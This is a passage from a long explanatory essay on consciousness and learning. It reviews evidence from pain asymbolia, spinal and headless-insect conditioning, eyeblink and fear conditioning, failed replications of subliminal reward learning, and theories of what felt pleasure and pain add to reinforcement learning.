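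Some people with congenital insensitivity to pain avoid injury better as they grow older, because others teach them to check for blood, heat and swelling. Knowledge can replace some of what pain does, but only if the person remembers to check.

### People who do not mind their pain

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, can feel that something has injured them but are not bothered by it. Aydede (2023), in *Pain and Pleasure*, suggests that in some cases the sensory element of pain remains while the affective element is weak or missing. Patients have reported similar experiences after prefrontal lobotomy and after cingulotomy, an operation on the front part of the brain that surgeons have used to treat chronic pain.

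Whether people with asymbolia are in pain at all depends partly on how pain is defined. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an unpleasant experience, and Aydede notes that this strictly excludes these patients, although they say they are in pain. Their case is relevant to the function of pain because they can sense an injury without disliking it, and their behaviour changes too. Moncoucy and colleagues write that they show no distress, do not ask for the stimulus to stop and do not protect themselves, even when the stimulus could do lasting damage. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that pain protects the body because it feels bad, and that detecting damage and reacting automatically are not enough to protect it.

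This is better evidence than congenital insensitivity, because the nociceptors work and the patient can say where the injury is. It supports the view that the unpleasantness of pain, or whatever brain process produces it, matters for protection. But the damage often lies in or near the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain that helps to process affect, so it might remove an unconscious evaluation of the injury as well as the feeling. If that evaluation normally causes both the unpleasantness and the self-protection, the patient would lose both, even if the unpleasantness itself had no effect.

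The loss may also extend beyond pain. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported that six people with asymbolia responded poorly to threatening gestures too. A raised fist does not hurt, so a loss of unpleasantness in the pain system can't fully explain this. The patients may have stopped caring about threats to their bodies in general, and their indifference to pain may be one result.

Drugs have a similar drawback. Opioids can make pain less unpleasant without weakening the sensation to the same degree, so one might give them to people with sprained ankles and see whether they stop limping. But opioids can also suppress responses that don't need feeling. Thorell and colleagues cite an experiment in which morphine injected into a rat's midbrain suppressed the withdrawal reflex, which is one such response. If the people did stop limping, the cause might be another effect of the drug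 rather than a change in what they felt.

### Speed, fixed form and local control

Clarac reports in *From Descartes to Pavlov* that dictionaries define a reflex as an automatic response that follows a stimulus after a very short delay, and that most people also expect it to be the same each time. If a muscle moves before a signal could travel to the brain and back, no feeling in the brain can have started the movement. But a slow response may still be unfelt, since the delay may come from slow fibres or from damage that takes time to build up.

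A fixed form is less informative. A simple circuit could produce a movement that is the same every time, but Pflüger's frog switched feet without a brain, so flexibility of that sort is poor evidence of feeling. Local control is the most informative of the three, because researchers can test it by cutting the connection to the brain or by studying people whose injuries have already cut it. If the response continues, it does not depend on anything the brain feels.

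This test works less well for responses that the brain controls. Lewes reported that young rabbits, dogs and cats cried out when he pinched their tails after he had removed the brain above the medulla. He granted that the cries were probably not signs of pain, but took them as signs of some kind of sensibility. Researchers now disagree about whether feeling requires the cerebral cortex or can arise in older parts of the brain, so even a cry that needs only the brainstem might involve feeling. Rethink Priorities counts grimaces, adjustments of posture and some features of human cries among the reactions that people produce unconsciously. People may also cry out deliberately because they are in pain and want help.

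The walker with a stone in her shoe may make both kinds of response. Her foot may lift before she feels anything. When she shifts her weight until her foot stops hurting, the feeling may guide her, or she may be responding to signals from the foot much as the frog responds to acid. Limping for the next mile is harder to explain that way, especially if she limps less when she has to catch a bus. She then has to weigh her sore foot against catching the bus when deciding how far to walk, and a reflex that responds only to the foot could not do that.

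## Which kinds of learning go on without awareness?

Pulling a burned hand off the stove is a reflex, but checking the dial a week later takes learning. In some forms of learning, an animal only changes its response to one stimulus. In others, it connects two stimuli, or connects its own action with what happened next. The simpler forms occur in creatures that have no brain, and sometimes no nerves.

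### Responding less and responding more

An animal habituates when it responds less and less to a stimulus that has no consequences. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon sleeps through the trains. Conversely, an animal sensitises when a stimulus, often a harmful one, makes it respond more strongly. The sea hare, a large marine slug, pulls in its gill if an experimenter shocks its tail while touching its siphon. Afterwards, a light touch on the siphon alone makes it pull in its gill quickly.

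Schukraft, in *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, reports that some plants and single-celled organisms habituate, and that a nematode worm and a single-celled pond organism can become sensitised. In humans, habituation is automatic and unconscious. Schukraft concludes that neither ability is much evidence of sentience. If single cells don't feel, then feeling isn't necessary for anything they can do.

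### A rule for learning from results

Pavlovian conditioning is learning that one stimulus predicts another, as when a dog comes to salivate at a bell that signals food. Instrumental conditioning is learning which actions bring reward or punishment, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. The two can happen together. A rat that presses the lever may also begin to salivate at the sight of it, though it does not salivate in order to get food.

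A short rule describes much of this learning. Let V be the value that an animal expects after a cue, r the value of what it actually gets, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each trial,

V ← V + α(r − V).

The term r − V is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Suppose α is 0.2, the reward is worth 10 and the animal at first expects nothing. On the first trial the error is 10, so V rises by 0.2 × 10, to 2. On the second the error is 8, and V rises to 3.6. On the third the error is 6.4, and V rises to 4.88. V rises by less each time because the reward is less surprising. After ten trials V is about 8.9. If there is instead no reward on the fourth trial, the error is −4.88 and V falls to about 3.9.

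In instrumental learning, the animal can store a separate value, V, for each action in each situation, and choose actions with higher values more often. A punishment counts as a negative reward, r. Computer scientists train programs with a version of this method called Q-learning.

The rule has no term for feeling. A program can follow it by subtracting and multiplying numbers. In an animal, r could be the strength of a pleasure or an unfelt signal from the tongue or gut. The values 2, 3.6 and 4.88 would be the same in either case. If the rule predicts an animal's behaviour well, that shows how the animal uses rewards to change its expectations, but not whether it enjoys them.

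The same goes for behaviour that looks like relief. Schukraft describes fruit flies that avoid a smell that regularly comes just before an electric shock, but approach one that comes just after. The flies may associate the later smell with feeling better. But the end of a shock is also an improvement, and a positive prediction error at that moment could raise the smell's value even in a fly that felt nothing.

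Some nerve cells behave much as the rule predicts. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey got a drop of juice it did not expect. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, they fired less than usual when it was due. The responses to unexpected, expected and missing juice resemble a positive error, no error and a negative error. Explaining the burst at the light requires a version of the rule that also keeps track of time, so that the light itself can produce a positive error. The recordings do not show whether the monkeys enjoyed the juice less once they expected it.

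### Learning below a cut

The spinal cord can learn associations on its own. Schukraft cites a 2009 experiment in which rats' severed spinal cords showed Pavlovian conditioning with electric shocks, although intact rats responded more strongly.

Instrumental learning may even be possible without input from the brain. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge worked with pairs of headless cockroaches. One insect in each pair got a shock whenever its leg dropped below a certain level. The other got a shock at the same moments, wherever its own leg was. Horridge then shocked each insect only when it lowered its own leg. The insects whose leg position had controlled the shocks from the start kept their legs up better. In the 1990s James Grau and colleagues found something similar in rats whose spinal cords they had cut. Rats that got a shock to a hind leg whenever it hung down learned to hold it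 up for longer. Their partners, which got the same shocks regardless of leg position, did not, and they still failed to learn when they could later control the shocks.

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that pairs like these can mislead if some animals react to shocks more strongly than others. If a strong reactor controls the shocks, it lifts its leg after a shock or two, and the shocks stop before its weaker partner has lifted its leg at all. If the weak reactor has control, it needs many shocks before it lifts its leg, which is more than enough to make its partner lift too. On average, the animals in control would hold their legs higher even if none of them had learned anything. Testing both animals later under the same condition largely avoids this problem, because chance decides which animals had control earlier.

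These experiments did more than hide a cue. In Grau's rats, signals from the leg could not reach the brain, so the rats could not have learned to keep the leg up because of pain or fear in the brain. Unless the spinal cord has feelings of its own, as Pflüger believed, the rats learned from the shocks without feeling displeasure. The cockroaches are a less clear case, because nobody knows whether insects feel or, if they do, whether the nerve centres in the body could be enough for feeling.

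The cord's learning is very limited, however. The shock arrives as soon as the leg drops, so the cord does not have to remember what the leg did, identify a signal or choose among several actions.

### A tone before a puff of air

Learning to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air is called eyeblink conditioning. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops first, leaving a silent gap of perhaps half a second or a second before the puff.

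In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire had people watch a silent film while they heard two sounds, only one of which signalled a puff of air. The participants then answered questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. In delay conditioning, people who had not worked out the relationship learned as well as those who had, but in trace conditioning only those who had worked it out learned. Clark and Squire also found that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, could learn with delay conditioning but not with trace conditioning.

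*In the Blink of an Eye* gives the usual explanation for the difference. The cerebellum can, without help from the cortex, link a tone and a puff that overlap. If there is a gap between them, the brain has to remember the tone until the puff comes, possibly using working memory.

A later experiment supports Clark and Squire on delay conditioning. In *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, eleven people did memory tasks during the training. They learned to blink at the tone, but when the experimenters asked whether they had noticed any relation between the tone and the puffs, nobody described the order or timing. They blinked at the tone about 14% less often than people who watched a film, so a busy working memory may have interfered with even this simple learning. However, three of the eleven had noticed that the tone and puff sometimes came together,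 so they were partly aware of the relation. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks have disputed the evidence that even delay conditioning happens without awareness. Questions at the end of a session may miss something that a person noticed briefly and then forgot.

At most, these experiments hid the link between the tone and the puff. The puff was still unpleasant, and six of the eleven people who did memory tasks said the stimuli were annoying.

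If trace conditioning requires awareness, doctors could use it to look for awareness in people who cannot speak. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tried it with patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state after brain damage. One tone came half a second before a puff of air, and another tone came without a puff. Some patients began to tense the muscles around the eye after the first tone, more strongly as the puff approached. Patients who learned more were more likely to recover. Healthy people under a general anaesthetic did not learn.

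The patients could not report what they experienced, although the experimenters hid nothing from them. Bekinschtein and colleagues inferred that some of them might be partly conscious. Someone who doubts that trace conditioning requires awareness could equally infer that it can happen without it. The anaesthetised people did not learn, which gives some support to the first interpretation. But anaesthetics also disrupt memory and many other brain functions, so they might prevent learning for reasons unrelated to awareness.

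### Fear of something one did not notice

In fear conditioning, a neutral picture or sound comes before something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, until the picture or sound produces signs of fear by itself. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* lists several experiments in which people showed bodily arousal in response to stimuli they had not consciously perceived, after those stimuli had repeatedly preceded an arousing event. The unpleasant event itself was not hidden from them.

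In 2020 Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies in which researchers tried to keep people from knowing which stimulus predicted an unpleasant event, and checked whether they had succeeded. Many of the studies had weak tests of awareness or hid the relationship poorly. Researchers who used better methods were less likely to conclude that people had learned without awareness. Mertens and Engelhard also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. They could not identify any conditions under which unaware learning reliably appeared, and concluded that there was no convincing evidence for it.

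The answer might depend on which sign of fear researchers measure. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, used two stimuli that were hard to tell apart, one of which signalled threat. Only the 16 people who could say which was which came to sweat more at the threatening one. The 18 who could not still showed conditioning of the startle reflex, a sudden blink or jump that is stronger in people who are afraid. Sweating may therefore depend more than startle on what people know. But this is one small experiment, and Mertens and Engelhard's review gives reason to be cautious about it.

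Whether learning requires awareness may depend more on the details of the task than on whether psychologists class it as Pavlovian or instrumental. In human fear conditioning experiments, the person has to identify a particular picture and remember which one came before the shock. These demands could explain why people might need awareness for fear conditioning, even though it looks simpler than the instrumental learning seen in headless cockroaches and in rats' severed spinal cords.

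### Winning money from symbols one cannot see

The best-known evidence that people can learn to act on an unseen cue comes from Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. On each trial, a strange symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking images, and the participant then either took a risk or played safe. Taking the risk won a pound after one symbol, lost a pound after another, and had no effect after a third. The risky response was pressing a button for some participants and not pressing it for others. The experimenters told participants to follow their intuition, since they would not see the symbols.

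Over three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols in each, the 20 participants won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have won them about nothing. By halfway through a session they were choosing correctly about 63% of the time, and they did not improve after that. When the experimenters later showed them the symbols without masks, they preferred the ones that had won them money, although nobody recognised any. Pessiglione and colleagues also fitted a Q-learning model to each person's choices. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area deep in the brain that receives dopamine signals, rose and fell with the values and prediction errors in the model.

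Pessiglione and colleagues note that people would have learned the task in one or two trials if the symbols had been visible. Awareness of the symbols would therefore greatly improve the learning without being necessary for it.

To check that participants could not see the symbols, the experimenters showed them two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they were the same. The average score was 48%, and the average d′, a measure of sensitivity, was 0.08 ± 0.20, where 0.20 appears to be the standard error. The true average could therefore have been as high as about 0.5. Choosing correctly 63% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.66 (twice the z of 0.63, if people take the risk on half the trials). So the test could not rule out that participants were almost as sensitive to the symbols as the learning required. They also had to remember the first symbol until the second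 appeared, which made the test harder than simply seeing something. The experimenters excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and who won unusually large amounts. Excluding them was reasonable, but their winnings suggest that even glimpses of the symbols can be very profitable in this task.

People who guessed better on the awareness test did not win reliably more money, which counts against the idea that partial sight explains the result. But with 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation was 0.26, and it would have had to be about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

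Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people could learn from masked cues how to win money, but only when they were attending to where the cue appeared. They did not learn if something briefly drew their attention elsewhere.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The results since then have mostly been negative. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, first repeated the task with masks and money, after changing it to make learning easier to detect. In a second experiment they used continuous flash suppression, which can hide a picture for longer than masks can, so that the symbol, the response and the outcome could overlap in time. They also replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself. They report evidence that people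 did not learn in either experiment. The second result means that the time between symbol and outcome can't be the only obstacle.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, added an awareness check to every trial. After responding, people said whether the masked symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer, even a hunch. The experimenters counted them as aware on that trial if they were right and had some confidence. Of the 40 people recruited, 27 remained in the main analysis after the experimenters excluded those who were aware too often. On the remaining trials, the average d′ for choosing correctly was 0.07.

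To calculate the Bayes factor, they assumed that any learning would be about as large as Pessiglione and colleagues had found in 2008. By convention, a value above 3 supports learning, a value below a third supports its absence, and anything in between is inconclusive. The value was 0.266, which means the data were almost four times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned that much. This supports the absence of learning, but only just, and the result would have been inconclusive if the experimenters had expected a d′ much smaller than 0.6.

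On the trials where people were aware of the symbol, the Bayes factor for learning was 0.945, which is inconclusive. Some people had only five such trials, so they may have had too little practice to learn. The behavioural results therefore don't show that awareness determined whether people learned.

The participants' heartbeats gave clearer results. People's hearts tend to slow more after they learn they were wrong than after they learn they were right. When people had seen the symbol, the gap between heartbeats just after the feedback was about 23 milliseconds longer for a loss than for a win. When they had not seen it, the difference was about 1 millisecond, with a Bayes factor of 0.155, which supports there being no difference. In both cases, they could see the token they had won or lost. Skora and colleagues suggest that people did not register a loss as a mistake when the symbol was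 unseen because it had given them nothing to expect. If so, a visible loss is not enough to produce the usual bodily response to error. The heart measurements can't show whether the loss felt bad.

*Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2023) is the registered replication of the 2008 study. Registered means that the researchers set out their methods and analyses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose an analysis afterwards to get the answer they wanted. They followed the original design and added Bayesian analyses. They planned a second experiment with improved methods if the first succeeded, but the first failed. The entry for the 2008 paper, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, in FORRT's database of replications records the replication as failed and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence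 of unconscious learning". The entry lists no other replication.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people could use what they had already learned about symbols without being aware of seeing them. They recruited 38 people and analysed data from 25. In one condition, participants tried to learn from masked symbols for 70 trials. Their average d′ was 0.03, and a Bayes factor of 0.06 strongly supported the null hypothesis that they performed at chance. In the other condition, they learned from visible symbols and did very well, with a d′ of 2.90. The experimenters then masked those same symbols, and performance fell to chance, with a Bayes factor of 0.08.

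These numbers depend on the expected effect. For the 2024 experiment, Skora and colleagues had planned to use an expected d′ of 0.7, as before, but changed it to 1.79, which was how well people had done in the 2023 study with symbols that were just visible. Expecting a larger effect makes it easier for a result near zero to support the null. However, they report that the conclusion about learning holds for any expected d′ above 0.32, which includes the original 0.7. The two experiments are therefore strong evidence against learning as large as that reported in 2008, but they don't exclude a very small amount. A d′ of 0.2, or about 54% correct, would still be roughly compatible with the 2022 results.

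Extensive practice does not seem to help either. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained people for 400 trials to take or pass up pictures of ice cream paired with different symbols (100 people were recruited and 75 remained in the analysis). By the end of training they were right at least 98% of the time. With briefly shown but visible symbols, they were right 86% of the time when the correct response was the same as in training. With masked symbols, they were right on only 46% of the trials when they should have taken the ice cream, and on 56% when they should have passed. The difference arose because they tended to pass when they could not see the symbol, not because they recognised some of the symbols.

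### Is the symbol unseen, or is the signal too weak?

Skora and colleagues take the failure to use well-learned symbols as evidence that instrumental behaviour depends on conscious awareness. They argue that people must combine a symbol, an action and an outcome across time and across distant parts of the brain, and that an unconscious signal is too brief and too local for that. But in the 2024 and 2025 experiments, the masked symbols could not set off even a response that people had practised many times. This could also be because the masks left too little of the signal for any system to use, conscious or not.

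In reply, Skora and colleagues point out that people have learned simple associations between sights and sounds under similar masks, so some of the signal must get through. People also learned well from symbols that were only just visible, which shows that the task is not too hard but doesn't separate the effect of awareness from that of signal strength.

Some objections to earlier research do not apply here. Including a few trials on which people glimpsed the symbol would have made them appear to learn unconsciously, so it cannot explain why they did not learn. Misplaced attention is not an obvious explanation either, since participants had a cross to look at before each symbol. However, most of the failed attempts share a lead researcher and many procedures. Skora and colleagues suggest that people might learn with many more trials, or after sleep.

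If a rat's severed spinal cord can learn from the consequences of a leg's position, then instrumental learning as such does not require awareness, unless the cord is aware. So the more cautious conclusion is that people seem to learn little or nothing about which masked symbols bring rewards. The cord gets a strong signal about the leg's position and an immediate shock, while the person gets a faint picture and has to work out which of several it was.

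### Rewards that people do not feel

Moncoucy and colleagues propose that feelings helped to make instrumental conditioning possible, among other abilities, because an animal could use the pleasure or displeasure it felt to judge roughly how good or bad its last action was. The masking experiments do not test this proposal, because they hid the symbols but not the money or tokens that participants won or lost. The participants' failure to learn therefore does not show that learning required them to feel anything about their winnings.

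To test the proposal, an experimenter would have to let people perceive the cue and the action but remove any feeling about the reward. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on fish pain, describes a human experiment that comes close, in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever to get very small doses of morphine that they said they could not feel. In other experiments in the review, people gripped a handle harder after a subliminal image of a large sum of money than after one of a small sum. Those experiments hid the cue to the reward, as Pessiglione and colleagues did, but the morphine experiment seems to have hidden the effect of the reward itself.

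If the reports were accurate, an unfelt reward kept people working. But the reports may have been inaccurate, because someone used to large doses of heroin might describe a faint effect as nothing. The experimenters had also told people what to do, so they did not have to learn from the morphine that the lever was worth pressing. According to the review, nobody knows whether unnoticed rewards could lead people to press harder if they had to learn the task from scratch. Grau's rats did learn a task from scratch, but the task was only to hold up a leg.

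## What could felt pleasure and pain add to learning?

A self-driving car can learn to avoid danger if its designers give it a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome, and set low scores for near-collisions. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, use this example to challenge the idea that animals do better because they feel. The score drives the car's actions directly, so feeling seems to add nothing. They call such a system an "AI zombie" and ask why we feel anything if it is possible to do well without feeling.

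The challenge undermines several familiar answers. Pain may motivate an animal to leave a place, make it avoid the place later, and help it work out which of its actions was to blame, but a system could do all of this with information alone. Programs already solve the last problem, which computer scientists call credit assignment, by adjusting stored numbers. Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger have proposed that regret makes people absorb the norms of their group. But Kolodny and colleagues ask why regret has to hurt, when a person could make a mental note not to do the same thing again.

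Animals might still use feeling where the car uses a score. But to explain what feeling adds, we would have to identify something the score alone doesn't provide.

### Pain as a price

Kolodny and colleagues base their answer on the biology of signals. A peacock's tail is a burden, and in 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that this makes it a reliable sign of quality, because a weak male could not sustain one. Nestlings' begging may work in a similar way. Each chick would gain by begging as if it were starving, but begging uses energy, so a chick that has just eaten has less reason to do it.

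They propose that several plans compete in the brain to control behaviour. Each plan in their model has an account that reflects how much confidence it has earned, and every plan must pay the same cost from its account to compete. Plans with large balances can best afford this, so they are more likely to win. A process called the critic then assesses the result and either adds to the winner's account or fines it. Plans that keep turning out badly run out of credit. In this theory, pain is paying the cost, and pleasant experiences top up the accounts.

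Kolodny and colleagues give no numbers, but an invented example shows how this might work. Suppose someone is reaching for blackberries deep in a bramble. Her plan to push on has a balance of 12 points, and her plan to try from the other side has 3. Because of the thorns, a plan must give up 4 points to go ahead. Only the first plan has enough, so she pushes on and its balance falls to 8. If the berries are good, the critic adds 6, raising the balance to 14 and putting the plan in a better position next time. If the berries are sour, the critic adds nothing. After three such failures in a row, the balance is 0 and the plan can no longer compete.

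Unlike an expected reward, the balance also reflects what it took to get the reward. The model could therefore help explain why people sometimes accept pain for a later benefit, as when someone carries a very hot pot back to the stove instead of dropping it.

However, a program could do the same subtraction, 12 minus 4, without feeling anything. Kolodny and colleagues reply that feeling pain and incurring the cost are the same thing, so there is no separate feeling to explain. They rely on a theory that all experience consists in how a system's internal states change over time. Someone who accepts this theory can explain why the cost hurts, but the comparison with peacocks and chicks gives no independent reason to accept it.

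Kolodny and colleagues also consider why evolution did not just make the critic suppress any plan that had failed. They concede that this might have worked equally well. Pain may have arisen by chance and then been hard to lose, much as chicks can keep begging noisily even if all of them would do better in a quiet nest. They add that pain may make behaviour more flexible, but they do not show that a system with unfelt penalties would be less flexible.

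It is also unclear how a uniform penalty would produce pain's usual effects. If thorns add the same penalty to every plan, pulling back is penalized too. Kolodny and colleagues could say that the urge to pull back comes from information about the damage, and that the penalty does something else. But people with pain asymbolia have this information and still seem to lack the urge to protect themselves. This fits better with the ordinary view that people act to stop pain because it is unpleasant.

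The model does make a testable prediction. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that the competing plans correspond to loops of nerve cells connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Anatomists have distinguished about 50 areas in the mouse basal ganglia through which such loops pass. If the model is right, the loops should carry a record of each plan's balance, separate from the reward prediction error, and pain should reduce that balance. Finding such a record would be good evidence that the plans have balances, but would not settle whether a reduction in a plan's balance is what feels painful.

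### Where do rewards come from?

Feeling might instead help to produce the rewards. A programmer decides what counts as a reward for a program, but no one does this for an animal. An apple provides a taste, and something in the animal has to turn that taste into a reward. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, discusses this puzzle, which Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. One possibility is that brains have evolved mechanisms that convert sensations into hedonic signals (signals of pleasantness or unpleasantness). Another is that people also set themselves goals, such as going to graduate school, and their brains calculate rewards based on how close they are to reaching them.

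A step can be useful without being rewarding in itself. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans almost certainly isn't. But grinding has value because it leads to drinking, and learning can pass that value back to the grinding. So if feeling supplies the rewards, it could do so at only a few points and still influence everything that leads up to them.

Haas argues that minds constantly evaluate things as better or worse, as well as representing how they are. She bases this on the success of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards. She considers the stronger thesis that evaluation is more basic than perception or thought, but does not think the evidence is good enough to accept it. She also says that living creatures *experience* the world as better and worse, but the research she cites supports this less than it supports constant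 evaluation. For example, rewards influence where people move their eyes, but people are rarely aware of evaluating the places they might look. Haas also assumes that the brain assigns rewards subpersonally, by processes the person need not be aware of.

Feelings could be useful rewards because they come early. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, point out that a thirsty animal feels relief many minutes before water restores the salt balance of its body. An antelope can therefore stop drinking and leave a water hole full of predators. An early reward would also help the antelope learn, because it would come soon after the drinking. But the antelope might not have to feel the relief, since signals from the mouth and throat could reduce an unfelt measure of thirst just as quickly.

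### Habits and goals

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine make a more detailed proposal about what pleasure adds, which they call hedonic interface theory. The theory depends on a distinction between two kinds of instrumental learning. Someone acting from habit does what past rewards have trained her to do in that situation, and need not have any particular result in mind. Someone taking a goal-directed action expects a particular result and acts because she wants it. A driver who means to go to the shops might take her usual turning home out of habit.

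One way to describe the difference is that a habit relies on a single stored value for the action, while a goal-directed system calculates the value from what it expects to happen:

value of action = Σ P(outcome | action) × value of outcome.

P(outcome | action) is the probability that the action will bring that outcome, and Σ means adding up the results for all possible outcomes. Suppose pressing a lever brings sugar water half the time, and sugar water is worth 10 to a rat. Pressing then has a value of 5 in both systems. Now suppose the rat falls ill after drinking sugar water, and the value of sugar water drops to −4. The habit's stored value stays at 5 until more presses bring bad results. The goal-directed system can put the new value into the formula and get 0.5 × (−4) = −2, so the rat should stop pressing straight away.

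Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla used this difference to test what rats know, in an experiment that *Animal emotion* describes. Rats learned that pressing a lever brought one food, such as sugar solution, and that pulling a chain brought another, such as pellets. The experimenters then gave the rats one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Afterwards, the rats performed the action that had brought that food much less often. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions about equally, so the rats must have remembered which action went with which food.

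Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) report in *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* that humans and rodents both have these two kinds of learning, supported by corresponding brain networks.

### Tasting the food again

The formula does not explain how a goal-directed system finds out that a food has changed in value. Dickinson gives the example of a holiday in Sicily, where he ate a watermelon and then fell ill. The next day he went looking for another one, and he did not discover that melon now disgusted him until he tasted it.

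In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats behave in much the same way. The rats learned to press a lever for a new food, and the experimenters then made them averse to it by using lithium chloride to make them ill. The lever produced no food in the final test, so the rats could not discover its new taste by pressing. They pressed less only if they had tasted the food again between the illness and the test. Otherwise they pressed as if it were still good. Colwill and Rescorla's rats may also have tasted the food again before their test, since a rat that gets the same food with a second injection tastes it after having been ill.

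Rats also have to learn that a food has become more attractive. In 1992 Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for high-protein pellets or a starchy solution, both new to them. He then tested some when they were hungry and others when they were not, again without giving them any food. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had previously eaten the food while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

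*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes a similar result with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action brought pellets and the other brought a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats did not work harder for the solution unless they had first drunk it while thirsty. They had drunk it many times during training, but they apparently had not learned that it was good for thirst.

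Other behaviour can change without the animal tasting the outcome again. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts these results with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Rats learned that a metal stick popped out just before a spray of very salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that make rats crave salt. The next time the stick appeared, without the spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, though they had not tasted the salt again. Approaching a sign of salt is a Pavlovian response, since the rat gets the salt whatever it does.

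Dickinson and Balleine explain the difference by proposing that rats have two systems with limited communication between them. One responds to the body's needs and produces Pavlovian responses. The other stores knowledge about actions and their results. Hunger directly affects the first, but the second learns a food's value only when the rat eats it and likes or dislikes it. They propose that this liking or disliking is a conscious experience that evolved as an interface between the two systems.

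The rats' experience can only be inferred, since nobody can measure what they feel. Much of the inference's appeal comes from cases like Dickinson's. He felt disgust when he bit into the melon, and the disgust seems to have changed his mind about melons. If rats also have to taste a food before they change how hard they work for it, a similar feeling could be responsible.

But besides causing a feeling, tasting a food sends signals from the tongue to the brain. When the rat is hungry, thirsty or averse to the food, these signals could change the food's stored value without the rat feeling anything. An engineer could write a program with the same limitation as the rats, which would update the value of sugar water only when its sensor detected sugar water. After an illness, it would keep pressing the lever until it tasted the sugar water again. The rats' behaviour is therefore strong evidence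 that contact with the food updates its value, but only weak evidence that the feeling causes the update.

Experimenters have also separated incentive learning from outward signs of liking. Rats lick in a characteristic way when they taste something sweet, and hunger makes this response stronger. Blocking opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell or the ventral pallidum can prevent this increase while leaving the rats willing to work harder for sugar. Blocking them in the basolateral amygdala stops the rats from working harder but leaves the increase in licking. If the licking shows how much pleasure the rats feel, the value of the sugar can rise without a rise in pleasure, which is a problem for the theory. But the licking may be an automatic response to taste, so the drug may not have affected the pleasure.

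*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* describes a further difficulty. When an animal discovers that a food with an unfamiliar taste is nourishing, how much it likes the taste changes much less than how much it wants the food. If incentive learning worked only through changes in liking, it would leave out much of what the animal had discovered.

People might provide a better test, because they can say what they feel. Someone who had become averse to a drink could be given a taste too faint to notice. If she then chose the drink less often but sincerely denied feeling any disgust, its value to her would probably have changed without the feeling. If people's choices changed only when they reported disgust, that would support Dickinson and Balleine, though a taste too faint to notice might also be too faint to have any effect. It is also unclear how widely the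 theory applies to other animals, because according to *Animal emotion*, nobody had replicated these experiments in any animal except rats as of 2018.

Even if the theory is right, feeling may be necessary only while the animal is learning what the food is worth. Dickinson and Balleine hold that the animal afterwards stores this value "purely cognitively and affect free". On this view, a rat could press a lever for sugar without enjoying the thought of it. Moncoucy and colleagues, who quote this remark, are unsure about it. They regard the feeling of pleasure as a primary source of both motivation to pursue a goal and information about how desirable the goal is.

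### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka connect consciousness with a wider range of abilities, which they call unlimited associative learning. "Unlimited" here means that an animal could learn a vast number of things, although there are many things it could not learn.

A bird with this ability could learn about a new combination of features as a whole, for example that a berry is safe only if it is both red and smooth. It could learn that the berries are good in summer but bad in autumn, and revise this if they changed. It could learn that eating them makes it ill, even if the illness comes some time after the meal. If it knew that a certain bush was a sign of berries and then learned that a certain rock was a sign of the bush, it might head for the rock, even though it had never found berries there. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. The bird could also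 learn new combinations of movements for getting at the berries, and build on those to learn more complicated ones.

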